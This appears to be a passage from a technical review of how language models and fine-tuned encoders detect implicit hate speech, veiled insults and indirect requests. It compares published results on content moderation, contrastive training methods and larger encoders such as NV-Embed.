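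Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models apply the rule they are given. They wrote one criterion for conspicuously offensive wording, one for harmful intent, and one for usable instructions for causing harm. The table gives recall in percent on comments from news sites.

| | Offensive wording | Harmful intent |
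|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 | 52 |

All four models caught most of the offensive wording but missed a much larger share of the harmful intent. They also flagged many comments that the wording criterion was meant to exclude, such as those with mild, joking or quoted uses of offensive words. These models are much larger than the small classifiers but seem to have the same problem.

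The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched 84% of the intent labels. By that measure, at most about 11% of the news comments had harmful intent, so even a modest rate of wrong labels could account for many of the apparent misses. On another dataset, the same models caught 80% to 90% of harmful intent.

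The researchers also had each model classify the same text by two criteria, intent and instructions. When the correct answers differed, the models got both right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama, for example, wrongly flagged usable instructions in a question about which piracy websites to avoid. The question could be an indirect request for a list of such sites, but the instructions criterion covers only what the text itself provides.

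Definitions are also a poor substitute for knowing who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Agreement with annotators from those groups ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, so a model that treated the writer as an outsider would disagree with them even if it otherwise interpreted the post correctly.

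Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised F1 for four systems and lowered it for two. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but its scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts. It had become more lenient without getting better at telling them apart. The systems that wrote explanations began using the definitions' wording to justify either label.

Community-specific rules cause similar trouble. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that instruction-following models reached only moderate accuracy on Reddit and struggled with community rules that went beyond hate speech and incivility.

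Information about the topic has helped in at least one case. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on comments in Tigrinya without giving them labelled examples. Adding information about the video under discussion raised GPT-4o's score by 3.65 points and Claude's by 12.82. Without that information, GPT-4o scored 15 points below a small fine-tuned model.

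### False alarms and cost

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled themselves under Bluesky's policy. When given only short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The models were therefore responding to the policy, though some of the improvement may reflect greater caution in general. When asked which rules supported their decisions, two of the models never cited about half of the 177 rules.

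The table gives results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, with the full policy in the prompt.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models caught about five times as much harmful content as Bluesky's system, but between 45% and 69% of their flags were wrong. Because harmful posts were so rare, these errors affected only about 1% to 4% of the harmless posts. Fewer than 30 posts were harmful, so each one changes recall by about 4 percentage points. The models also judged each post without its thread, which Majumdar and colleagues consider a particular weakness when judging rudeness. The results don't separate veiled harm from open harm.

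Specialised safety models did worse. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44.

Examples can replace rules in a prompt. Gemini 3.5 labelled posts almost as well with past decisions in its prompt as with the written policy, but the labelling cost 2.7 times as much. The examples also have to resemble the posts. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, gave a small Llama model 48 labelled texts and asked it to detect toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. Its F1 was 88.7 on standard benchmarks and 79.5 on real posts from the social network Mastodon. When the prompt used examples from Mastodon and gave a reason for each label, F1 on the Mastodon posts rose to 87.5.

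Even without examples, this kind of moderation is slow. With the full policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute, or 70,000 a day, while a sentence encoder can handle 55 million short texts a day on one graphics processor. The comparison is rough because Gemma 4's posts included images. The two commercial models cost between $4 and $16 per 1,000 posts. Bluesky users wrote about 3.7 million posts a day in 2025, so checking them all at those prices would cost roughly $16,000 to $59,000 a day, although posts without images should be cheaper. Including each post's thread would cost more.

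A platform could instead use the expensive model only for messages that seem to need context. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict, from a comment alone, how much the previous comment would change its toxicity score. Of the 250 comments it ranked as most context-sensitive, 39.6% actually were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of randomly chosen comments. But most context-sensitive comments in their data seemed more toxic alone than in the conversation, so such a filter would mainly find potential false alarms. It is unlikely to pass on a message like "I know where your car is", which looks harmless by itself.

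## Training on implied meaning and using larger encoders

Besides adding context to the input, a developer can change the training or start from a larger encoder. Both could help with hints whose wording contains some clue to the implied meaning. Researchers have tested most of these methods on implicit hate speech, for which large labelled datasets exist, and much less on requests or threats.

### Pairing a hint with its meaning

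Ordinary fine-tuning gives a classifier only a label for each message. In the Implicit Hate Corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of Reddit and Twitter posts, annotators also wrote down what hateful posts imply. *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Park and Han, 2022) used these statements in a method called ImpCon.

ImpCon adds a contrastive loss to the usual cross-entropy loss. A hateful post's partner is its written implication. A harmless post has no such implication, so its partner is a copy with some words replaced by synonyms. The contrastive loss works like SimCSE's, but it compares each text with all the other texts in the batch as well as with their partners. The total loss is a weighted average of the two parts:

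$$L = \lambda L_{\text{ce}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{cl}}$$

Suppose we train a request classifier this way on a batch of two messages. "The air feels stuffy" is a request, and its partner is "Please open a window". "The shop opens at nine" is not a request, and its partner is "The store opens at nine". At first, the hint has a similarity of 0.3 to its partner and 0.4 to each of the other two texts. With a temperature of 0.3, its contrastive loss is

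$$-\log\frac{e^{0.3/0.3}}{e^{0.3/0.3}+2e^{0.4/0.3}} \approx 1.33$$

If training raises the first similarity to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.24.

With cross-entropy alone, the encoder could fit the hint's label by associating "stuffy" with requests. ImpCon also trains the encoder to place the hint near a sentence that shares none of its words. Other hints with the same implication, such as "It's warm in here", should end up nearby. However, if both hints are in one batch, the loss pushes them apart as a mismatched pair.

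Kim, Park and Han fine-tuned BERT on the Implicit Hate Corpus with and without ImpCon. Adding ImpCon barely changed F1 on that corpus (77.7 to 78.0) but raised it from 56.8 to 60.7 on SBIC. It also raised the average similarity between a post and its implication from 0.27 to 0.68 on pairs that BERT hadn't seen in training. The increase alone doesn't show that BERT learned what the posts meant, because unrelated texts might have moved closer too. But a plot of three implications and their posts suggests that related texts were closer than unrelated ones.

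On SBIC, most of the improvement from ImpCon came from fewer false alarms. It cut the share of harmless posts that BERT wrongly flagged from 35% to 26%, but recall on offensive posts rose only from 47% to 49%. Kim, Park and Han suspect that BERT still missed posts about groups that rarely appear in the training data.

Writing implications by hand is expensive. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that avoid it. One sorts posts into clusters automatically and moves the embeddings of posts in the same cluster closer together. With BERT, this method scored 65.2 on SBIC, higher than ImpCon.

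The other method, by Ocampo and colleagues (2023), moves the embeddings of implicit and explicit hateful messages about the same group closer together and separates hateful messages from harmless ones. A similar method for requests could pair "The air feels stuffy" with "Open the window", which would be practical because direct requests are easy to find. For hate speech, though, pairing messages by target could strengthen the association between a group's name and the hateful label, unless the training data include enough harmless messages about that group.

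### Harder counterexamples

An encoder learns little from a contrastive loss if the mismatched texts are easy to tell apart. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) therefore select the most confusing ones in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*. Their method, LAHN, keeps a queue of 512 to 2,048 recent embeddings from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow the main encoder's so that older embeddings remain comparable with newer ones.

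LAHN compares each training message only with queued texts that have the opposite label. It multiplies each text's similarity to the message by the probability that the classifier would wrongly give that text the message's label. The texts with the highest products become the hard negatives. The table shows invented values for the request "The air feels stuffy".

| Text labelled "not a request" | Similarity | Probability of "request" | Product |
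|---|---|---|---|
| "It's very warm for April" | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| "The air felt stuffy yesterday" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| "The shop opens at nine" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The remark about April ranks first because the classifier is more likely to get it wrong, even though the second text shares more words with the hint.

Kim, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested it on that corpus and on ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups written by the language model GPT-3. LAHN raised macro F1 from 59.35 to 63.94 on ToxiGen, but only from 79.95 to 80.11 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Adding the written implications raised the scores further, to 64.49 on ToxiGen and 80.58 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, so most of the gain on ToxiGen came without them.

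Small differences between these methods may not mean much. When Kim, Jin and colleagues ran ImpCon themselves with BERT, it scored 54.55 on SBIC, below both the 60.7 in the original study and the 57.05 they got with cross-entropy alone.

Jiang (2025) argues in *Learn from Failure* that standard training relies on attributes that merely happen to accompany the labels. Jiang's method uses the model's errors to choose difficult matching examples, whereas LAHN chooses difficult mismatches. In Cheremetiev and colleagues' comparison, Jiang's method scored 65.3 on SBIC, close to the clustering method's score.

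People can also write difficult examples. For the DynaHate dataset, annotators repeatedly tried to write messages that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong, sometimes by changing just enough of an existing post to reverse its label. Messages it misclassified went into its next training set. The table shows how well BERT transferred between datasets in Kim, Park and Han's experiments without an added contrastive loss.

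| F1 of BERT trained on | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77.7 | 56.8 | 53.1 |
| SBIC | 59.6 | 83.8 | 60.3 |
| DynaHate | 66.0 | 66.3 | 78.8 |

BERT trained on DynaHate did better on each of the other two datasets than BERT trained on the remaining one. It also beat the ImpCon model on SBIC. Dataset size doesn't explain all of this, since SBIC is slightly larger than DynaHate. But DynaHate also differs in which groups and kinds of hate it covers, so the advantage may not come only from the adversarial writing.

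Small edits can create a new shortcut. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, show why with a simple classifier. Suppose an annotator turns the request "The air feels stuffy" into the non-request "The air feels lovely". Let $x_r$ stand for the edited word, with a value of 1 for "stuffy" and −1 for "lovely", and let $x_c$ = 1 stand for the unchanged words. The predicted probability of a request is

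$$\hat y = \sigma(w_r x_r + w_c x_c)$$

Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 0.5, and the errors are −0.5 for the request and +0.5 for the edited version. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times the feature, so the two corrections to $w_c$ cancel, while those to $w_r$ add together. The classifier therefore learns to rely on the edited word and ignore the rest, and it would also label "The air felt stuffy yesterday" a request.

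Qiu and colleagues' remedy is a contrastive loss that compares each text with unrelated texts as well as with its edited version, so that the model also uses words other than the edited ones. They tested it on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another, but not on hate speech. They used four models, including a Sentence-BERT encoder, and the loss beat the methods they compared it with on three of four outside datasets for each task.

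### Writing out what a message implies

A developer can have a language model write down what a message implies and add that to the input, instead of teaching the encoder to infer it. Hoyle and colleagues (2023) took this approach, embedding implications written by a model. The language model then does some of the inference, but the developer has to run it on every message.

Cheremetiev and colleagues tried something similar on the Implicit Hate Corpus. They prompted a Llama 2 model without safety training to write up to 150 words of neutral background on each tweet. They then combined an embedding of this text with one from BERTweet, a BERT-style model for tweets. Macro F1 rose only from 77.06 to 77.34, and recall on hateful tweets fell slightly. Adding the tweet's predicted emotions instead of the background gave a macro F1 of 77.31.

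The content of the generated text may be part of the reason. In one example from Cheremetiev and colleagues, Llama explains what each word in the tweet "suggests" and adds almost no outside information. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer had much more success with the narrower question of whether a behaviour was common. However, their task was designed around unusual behaviour, so a developer would need to know which question suits each kind of hint.

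In *Euphemistic Abuse* (2023), a study of insults, Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues got a larger gain without asking a question. Crowdworkers paraphrased 97 plain insults without using abusive words. For example, "You are boring" became "You make watching paint dry an activity to look forward to". The dataset has 640 abusive sentences and 1,157 others, many of them harmless sentences that begin like an insult.

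The researchers prompted GPT-3 with each sentence and added up to 100 of its continuations to the classifier's input. They expected GPT-3 to sometimes follow a veiled insult with an open one, which is easier to detect. The table gives macro F1.

| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on earlier implicit-abuse datasets | 56.6 |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa trained on the new sentences | 64.5 |
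| The same, with GPT-3's continuations | 71.3 |
| An individual annotator | 78.3 |

Even a classifier that had never trained on the new sentences reached 68.4 by looking for explicit abuse in GPT-3's continuations, so the continuations must have contained useful information about the veiled insults. But generating 100 short continuations per message would be expensive for a platform with millions of messages a day.

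Training on the new sentences helped less than one might expect. The score of 64.5 comes from tests on paraphrases of insults that were absent from training. When Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues included other paraphrases of the same insults in the training set, the score rose only to 66.2, so the classifier had trouble with new wording even when it had seen the underlying insult.

### Sarcasm and speech-act labels

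Another option is to train first on a related task with more data. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, chose sarcasm because, like hate speech, it can hide hostility behind harmless words. They trained a network on top of an unchanged BERT model, first on 104,161 Reddit comments labelled for sarcasm and then on hate speech.

On ETHOS, a set of 998 comments with both explicit and implicit hate, the model with sarcasm training had higher recall than the comparison model (86.6% vs. 76.9%) and a higher F1 (81.6 vs. 75.6). But it had also trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus before ETHOS, while the comparison model appears, from the reported sample sizes, to have trained on ETHOS alone. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the more than 20,000 additional tweets labelled for hate.

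The test on implicit hate alone is more relevant here. Sarcasm training raised precision from 50.4% to 59.2% but lowered recall from 72.9% to 66.1%, so the model missed more implicit hate. Cabrera and colleagues report an F1 of 59.6 both before and after sarcasm training, although the precision and recall after training give about 62.5. They also say that the model still relied heavily on charged language.

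Speech-act labels are closer to what a threat or request classifier needs. In *Automated Speech Act Classification in Offensive German Language Tweets*, Plakidis, Leitner and Rehm (2025) divided 600 tweets into 1,959 sentences and other short segments. Annotators labelled the speech act in each segment, such as asserting, requesting, complaining or threatening. The best classifier, based on a German BERT model, reached a macro F1 of 68.68 on six broad categories.

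The broad classifier scored 91.45 on directives, which include requests, but many were easy to identify because more than half were user names that addressed someone. A classifier with narrower categories scored 87.84 on requests, and the researchers think question marks were probably the main clue. The broad classifier scored only 29.31 on segments that annotators couldn't interpret without more context. The dataset contains six threats, too few to train or test a threat detector.

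In an initial experiment, Plakidis and colleagues added speech-act labels to a classifier for offensive language, and its F1 fell from 67.99 to 65.31. The experiment used only 600 tweets, so it doesn't settle whether such labels help. The labels also don't distinguish direct from indirect acts. Plakidis and colleagues mention a 2020 study that made this distinction, but it covered only seven newspaper extracts.

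### Starting from a larger encoder

Cheremetiev and colleagues got their best results without special contrastive losses or added context. They added a small two-layer head to each of four general-purpose sentence encoders and fine-tuned them on labelled tweets. The encoders were E5 (560 million parameters), Stella (1.5 billion), Jasper (2 billion) and NV-Embed (7 billion). For comparison, they also fine-tuned three generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, averaging their token vectors to get an embedding.

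The table gives macro F1 after training on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The RoBERTa figures come from Kim, Jin and colleagues, and the LAHN model uses written implications.

| | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 79.95 | 55.03 | 47.34 | 59.35 |
| RoBERTa with LAHN | 80.58 | 64.01 | 49.54 | 64.49 |
| Qwen3-8B (generative) | 77.02 | 63.95 | 56.65 | 71.35 |
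| E5 | 79.58 | – | 58.93 | 71.25 |
| Stella | 79.70 | 72.60 | 63.21 | 80.16 |
| Jasper | 81.68 | 73.72 | 63.90 | 80.77 |
| NV-Embed | 81.19 | 76.96 | 72.62 | 84.84 |

E5's SBIC score is missing because the paper gives E5 the same F1 as Stella, even though E5's accuracy is much lower. The matching F1 is probably a misprint.

NV-Embed leads LAHN by less than a point on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the training dataset, but by more than 20 points on new data from ToxiGen. A developer who tested only on the training dataset would see little reason to use NV-Embed, which needs far more computing power.

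Size alone doesn't explain NV-Embed's lead. Qwen3-8B is larger but scored about the same on ToxiGen as E5, and the other two generative models did worse. NV-Embed also began as a generative model, Mistral 7B, but then went through contrastive training with hard negatives. That training may explain its lead, but Cheremetiev and colleagues didn't fine-tune Mistral without it, so their comparison can't confirm this.

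Large encoders don't always score higher. ConPrompt, a BERT-based method that first trains on machine-written statements about minority groups, scored 88.85 when trained and tested on SBIC, compared with 87.02 for the larger NV-Embed.

NV-Embed's gain on the Implicit Hate Corpus came from precision rather than recall. Of the tweets it flagged, 69% were hateful, compared with 61% for BERTweet, but it caught 80% of the hateful tweets and BERTweet caught 82%. Lowering NV-Embed's threshold would probably raise recall at the expense of some precision. The paper doesn't report precision and recall for the tests on other datasets, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point lead on ToxiGen comes from catching more hate.

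NV-Embed is slower than the smaller encoders but still practical. On one H100 GPU, it handled 184 texts per second, or about 16 million a day, compared with 106 million a day for E5. NV-Embed could therefore check a day's Bluesky posts on a single GPU in under six hours.

### Whether fine-tuning does the damage

Bihani and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches encoders to associate surface wording with labels. If that were the main problem, a fine-tuned encoder should do worse on unfamiliar datasets than the same encoder left unchanged. Cheremetiev and colleagues' results allow this comparison because they also trained a head on each unchanged encoder. They call this linear probing, although their head has two layers. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the unchanged encoder and the second is for the fine-tuned one. They trained all the classifiers on the Implicit Hate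 Corpus.

| | Implicit Hate Corpus | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 72.76 → 79.58 | 62.39 → 58.93 | 67.07 → 71.25 |
| Stella | 79.15 → 79.70 | 62.27 → 63.21 | 74.57 → 80.16 |
| Jasper | 78.32 → 81.68 | 62.14 → 63.90 | 74.93 → 80.77 |
| NV-Embed | 79.83 → 81.19 | 65.61 → 72.62 | 76.57 → 84.84 |

Fine-tuning helped in seven of the eight tests on other datasets, although Stella's and Jasper's small gains on DynaHate could be due to chance. NV-Embed gained more on DynaHate and ToxiGen than on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, which suggests that it didn't mainly learn cues specific to that dataset.

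E5 on DynaHate is the exception, though the harm is limited. Its macro F1 fell by 3.5 points, but its accuracy rose slightly, from 62.7% to 63.1%. Fine-tuning apparently skewed its predictions further toward one label without increasing the number of errors. When E5 was trained on SBIC instead, fine-tuning raised its DynaHate score from 59.23 to 63.84. The outcome therefore depends on the training data as well as the encoder.

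Fine-tuning also reduced misses on the Implicit Hate Corpus itself. Recall on hateful tweets rose from 67% to 79% for E5 and from 69% to 80% for NV-Embed. Precision rose for E5 but fell by 4 points for NV-Embed.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning generally makes encoders worse at implicit hate, but they don't rule out shortcuts. Testing on another dataset reveals a shortcut only if it stops working there. All four datasets contain many posts about minority groups, so a classifier that relied partly on the groups' names could do well on all of them. The Purdue studies also used smaller encoders than the ones tested here, and the only loss in the table is for the smallest encoder.

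Cheremetiev and colleagues found some signs that NV-Embed relies on topics. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful, and to classify hateful tweets about the American far right as harmless. When they gave it the same short insult about five different groups, its predicted probability of hate ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. With "they" in place of a group, the probability was 0.41. Some of that drop is reasonable, since hate speech needs a protected target and "they" doesn't name one.

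### New datasets bring new cues

Training on implied meaning can only help if the harmless examples are hard enough. Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues tested this by keeping the veiled insults the same and changing the harmless sentences in both the training and test sets:

| Source of the harmless sentences | Macro F1 of RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers completing the openings of insults | 64.5 |
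| GPT-3 completing the same openings | 82.2 |
| Ordinary tweets from an older dataset | 95.7 |

When the harmless examples were ordinary tweets, the classifier only had to separate them from sentences that crowdworkers had invented. It could do this by style and still appear to have almost solved the task. A developer who collected hints carefully but took the harmless examples from elsewhere could get the same misleading result without noticing.

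Using a stronger language model to write the harmless examples doesn't stop classifiers from learning surface wording. When Wiegand and Ruppenhofer had GPT-4 write normal counterparts to their sentences about odd behaviour, the counterparts averaged 11.3 tokens and the originals 7. A bag-of-words baseline reached an F1 of 80.4 on this data, compared with 48.8 on the carefully balanced version. According to Wiegand, Kampfmeier and colleagues, a 2022 study had found heavy biases in most implicit-abuse datasets.

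Large encoders are also trained on so much text that it may include the test posts from public datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the published training details of their encoders and found no mention of the four hate-speech datasets. This makes deliberate training on them less likely, but a general web collection could still contain copies. Training on a post without its label would probably improve test scores less than training on both, but many copies of a dataset include the labels. Newly written test messages would avoid the problem.

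Even a clean test of implicit hate doesn't measure how well a classifier recognises indirect speech acts. NV-Embed was often confident and correct on tweets that call for immigrants to be deported. The corpus counts these tweets as implicit because they contain no slurs, but many are direct demands. The hateful tweets that NV-Embed confidently missed seemed to require background knowledge, such as what a particular political movement stands for. More knowledge might fix those errors without making the classifier better at recognising veiled threats.

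Sun and colleagues call for training data built around what people mean beyond the literal sentence. Among these studies, the veiled insults come closest to such data. For example, "No one would describe you as a hero" is literally a statement but is also an insult. The classifier with GPT-3's continuations caught 71% of the insults that are established idioms, such as "You are not the sharpest tool in the box", but only 45% of those that combine praise with criticism, such as "You are excellent at breaking things". The first figure is rough because there were only about 28 idioms, but one would expect a difference in this direction if conventional wording is easier to learn than newly invented remarks.
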